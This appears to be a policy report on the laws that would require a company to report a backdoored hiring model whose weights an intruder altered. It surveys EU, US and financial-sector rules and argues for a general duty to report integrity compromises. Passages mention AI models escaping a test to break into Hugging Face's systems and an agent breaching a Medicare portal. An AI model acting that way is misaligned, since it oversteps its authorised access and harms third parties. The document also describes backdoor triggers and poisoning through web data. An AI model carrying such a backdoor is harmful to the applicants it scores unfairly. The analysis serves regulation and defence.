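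Under Article 73, a provider usually has 15 days to report, and less time for deaths and some widespread infringements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the duty to report arises once the provider has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and that the first report can be incomplete. The article also prohibits the provider from altering the system before informing the authorities if the change could affect a later investigation of the cause. A company that tried to repair the damage by retraining its only copy of a suspect model could violate this rule.

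### General-purpose models in the EU

Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Ohio company isn't such a developer, but if the backdoor were in a base model it had licensed from one, that developer might have to report.

A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a violation of fundamental rights. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, the category that best fits an intruder who alters weights. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*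 (2025), developers that sign the code also promise updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

It is unsettled whether a breach that injures nobody counts as a serious incident under the Act itself. The question arose in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody has reported that anyone had tampered with the models. OpenAI told the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover the attack, and note that the Commission's guidance, which includes cybersecurity breaches, isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report the attack, but that future incidents may fall outside the law.

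OpenAI didn't file a formal report on another incident, called RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. A developer that discovered a dormant backdoor would have the same difficulty deciding whether to report it, and could point to even less harm.

### Cybersecurity laws

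Europe's cybersecurity laws come closer to covering an altered model because they take into account what an incident could cause as well as what it has caused.

Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU to report severe incidents affecting a product's security. These include incidents that could damage the product's ability to protect important data or functions, so a backdoor might qualify even if its trigger has never appeared. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month. The manufacturer files once through a shared platform, and the notice goes to a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

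The law generally doesn't cover a service that customers use only over the internet, so the hosted hiring model probably falls outside it. If employers installed the model on their own computers, the company would probably have to report. The law exempts medical devices.

NIS2, an EU directive that member states implement through their own laws, covers many hosted services, hospitals, energy companies and other important organizations. It defines incidents to include events that compromise the integrity of data or services. For cloud providers, a 2024 EU regulation classes an incident as significant if a suspected malicious act compromises the integrity of data related to the service. Weights are stored data and the service depends on them, so the Ohio company probably has to report if it counts as a cloud provider. The deadlines are again 24 hours, 72 hours and one month.

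Since January 2025, a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has required banks, insurers and other financial companies in the EU to report major technology incidents, including those that damage the integrity of data. They must send the first notice within four hours of deciding that an incident is major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A bank probably wouldn't have to report a compromise of the hiring model, because it can serve its customers without that model, but it might well have to report a backdoor in its credit model.

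### Telling investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a listed company to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers unauthorized events on a company's systems that jeopardize confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a company may have to disclose an incident even if no data was stolen.

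If the hiring model brings in most of the Ohio company's revenue, the backdoor is probably material, because customers may leave and applicants may sue. If the model is a minor product, investors may never hear about the backdoor. Poisoning through public web pages fits the definition less well, since the attacker never enters the company's systems. Banking groups asked the SEC to withdraw this requirement in 2025, so companies should check whether it still applies.

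### Where the hiring model must be reported

| Law | In force in December 2026? | Does the case trigger it? | Who reports to whom, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws | Yes | No. Nobody acquired or viewed personal information | Nobody |
| GDPR | Yes | Arguably, and very probably if the model replaced scores already on file | The company tells employers without undue delay; they tell their data protection authority within 72 hours, and applicants if the risk is high |
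| California SB 53 | Yes | No. It isn't a frontier model, and nobody was hurt | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | No, from the beginning of 2027 | No, for the same reasons | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Formally yes, but probably not for hiring systems until December 2, 2027 | Probably not yet | For a system launched after that date, the provider tells the national authority, usually within 15 days |
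| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Yes | No, unless the change was in a powerful base model | The base model's developer would tell the AI Office, within two to 15 days under the code |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, for reporting | Probably not, because the company hosts the model | If employers installed the model, the company would send a first warning within 24 hours |
| NIS2 | Yes, through national laws | Probably, if the company counts as a cloud provider | The company warns the national authority or response team within 24 hours |
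| DORA | Yes | Probably not | A bank would tell its financial supervisor within 24 hours at most |
| SEC disclosure rule | Yes | Only if the incident is material | The company tells investors within four business days of deciding that it is |

NIS2 sets the most urgent deadline in this case. If the company became aware of the incident at 9 a.m. on December 1, its early warning would be due by 9 a.m. on December 2. If it told the employers on the afternoon of December 1, the employers would have until the afternoon of December 4 to notify under the GDPR. If the company decided on Friday, December 4, that the incident was material, it would have until Thursday, December 10, to tell investors.

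American applicants whom the model rejected have no right to a notice under any law in the table. European applicants might get one, but only if the employer accepts that this is a personal data breach and considers the risk high. If the intruder had copied a file of Social Security numbers and left the model alone, the company would have had to notify the people listed in it.

### Whether there should be a general duty

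A legislature could close these gaps by requiring companies to report any integrity compromise, even if no data leaked and no one was injured. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025, and that other proposed systems had different and sometimes conflicting goals.

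Current state laws require a report only once it is established that an incident involved deception or increased the risk to the public. Arnold and Llerena argue that this is backward, because investigators often need more information to establish those facts. Governments would hear about mass deaths or enormous damage anyway, so they learn little if companies report only those. The same reasoning applies to altered models, since a customer that learns of a backdoor early can stop using the model and search its past decisions before it causes injury.

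Voluntary disclosure has been slow. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A duty to report would also produce some of the figures that insurers and researchers lack.

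The main difficulty is that companies often can't confirm that a model has been compromised. Even a good scanner flags more clean models than altered ones when backdoors are rare. If the law required a report for every positive result, most reports would be false alarms, and each could damage a supplier's reputation. A company could also avoid having to report by not testing its models. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments: companies have a reason to do them badly or not at all if they trigger reporting but the law sets no minimum standard for them.

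A company that deploys a model, however, often needs its provider's evidence to confirm the cause. If the rules required strict proof before a report, the hospital would not have to report, because its provider had refused to help.

Reports can help attackers, too. An intruder who reads a public notice learns that investigators have found the backdoor. If the notice names the trigger, other people can use that trigger against copies that are still running. Confidential reporting reduces this risk, and California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. But customers still need a warning, and a secret shared with thousands of them is hard to keep. Their notice could list the versions to withdraw without revealing the trigger.

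Companies also worry that a report will become evidence against them. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That doesn't prevent a claimant from using the facts in the report. Frequent reports would also be expensive for small companies, and a regulator without enough specialists might not read them. Arnold and Llerena suggest brief first notices followed by fuller reports, with periodic summaries of less urgent incidents.

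These objections count heavily against a duty to report every suspicion, but much less against a duty to report changes that a company can prove. Investigators can often show within days that a deployed model's weights differ from the approved version and that nobody authorized the change. This proof could be enough to require the company to notify customers and, confidentially, a regulator, even if nobody yet knows what the change does. The duty could be limited to models that make important decisions about people or can act on computer systems, which would spare most small developers.

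Poisoned training data needs a different threshold, because anyone who collects text from the web will pick up some malicious pages, most of which will have no effect. The duty to report could begin when tests show that the planted material changed a released model's behavior. Some poisoned models would go unreported because nobody had found the trigger, but any reporting law would have this limit.

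The Ohio company could have written its first notice on December 1. In it, the company could have said that someone had changed the model's weights without approval, given the dates the altered version ran, and told employers to stop using its scores. It could also have said that the union's name lowered an applicant's score, that it didn't know whether there were other triggers, and when it would report again.
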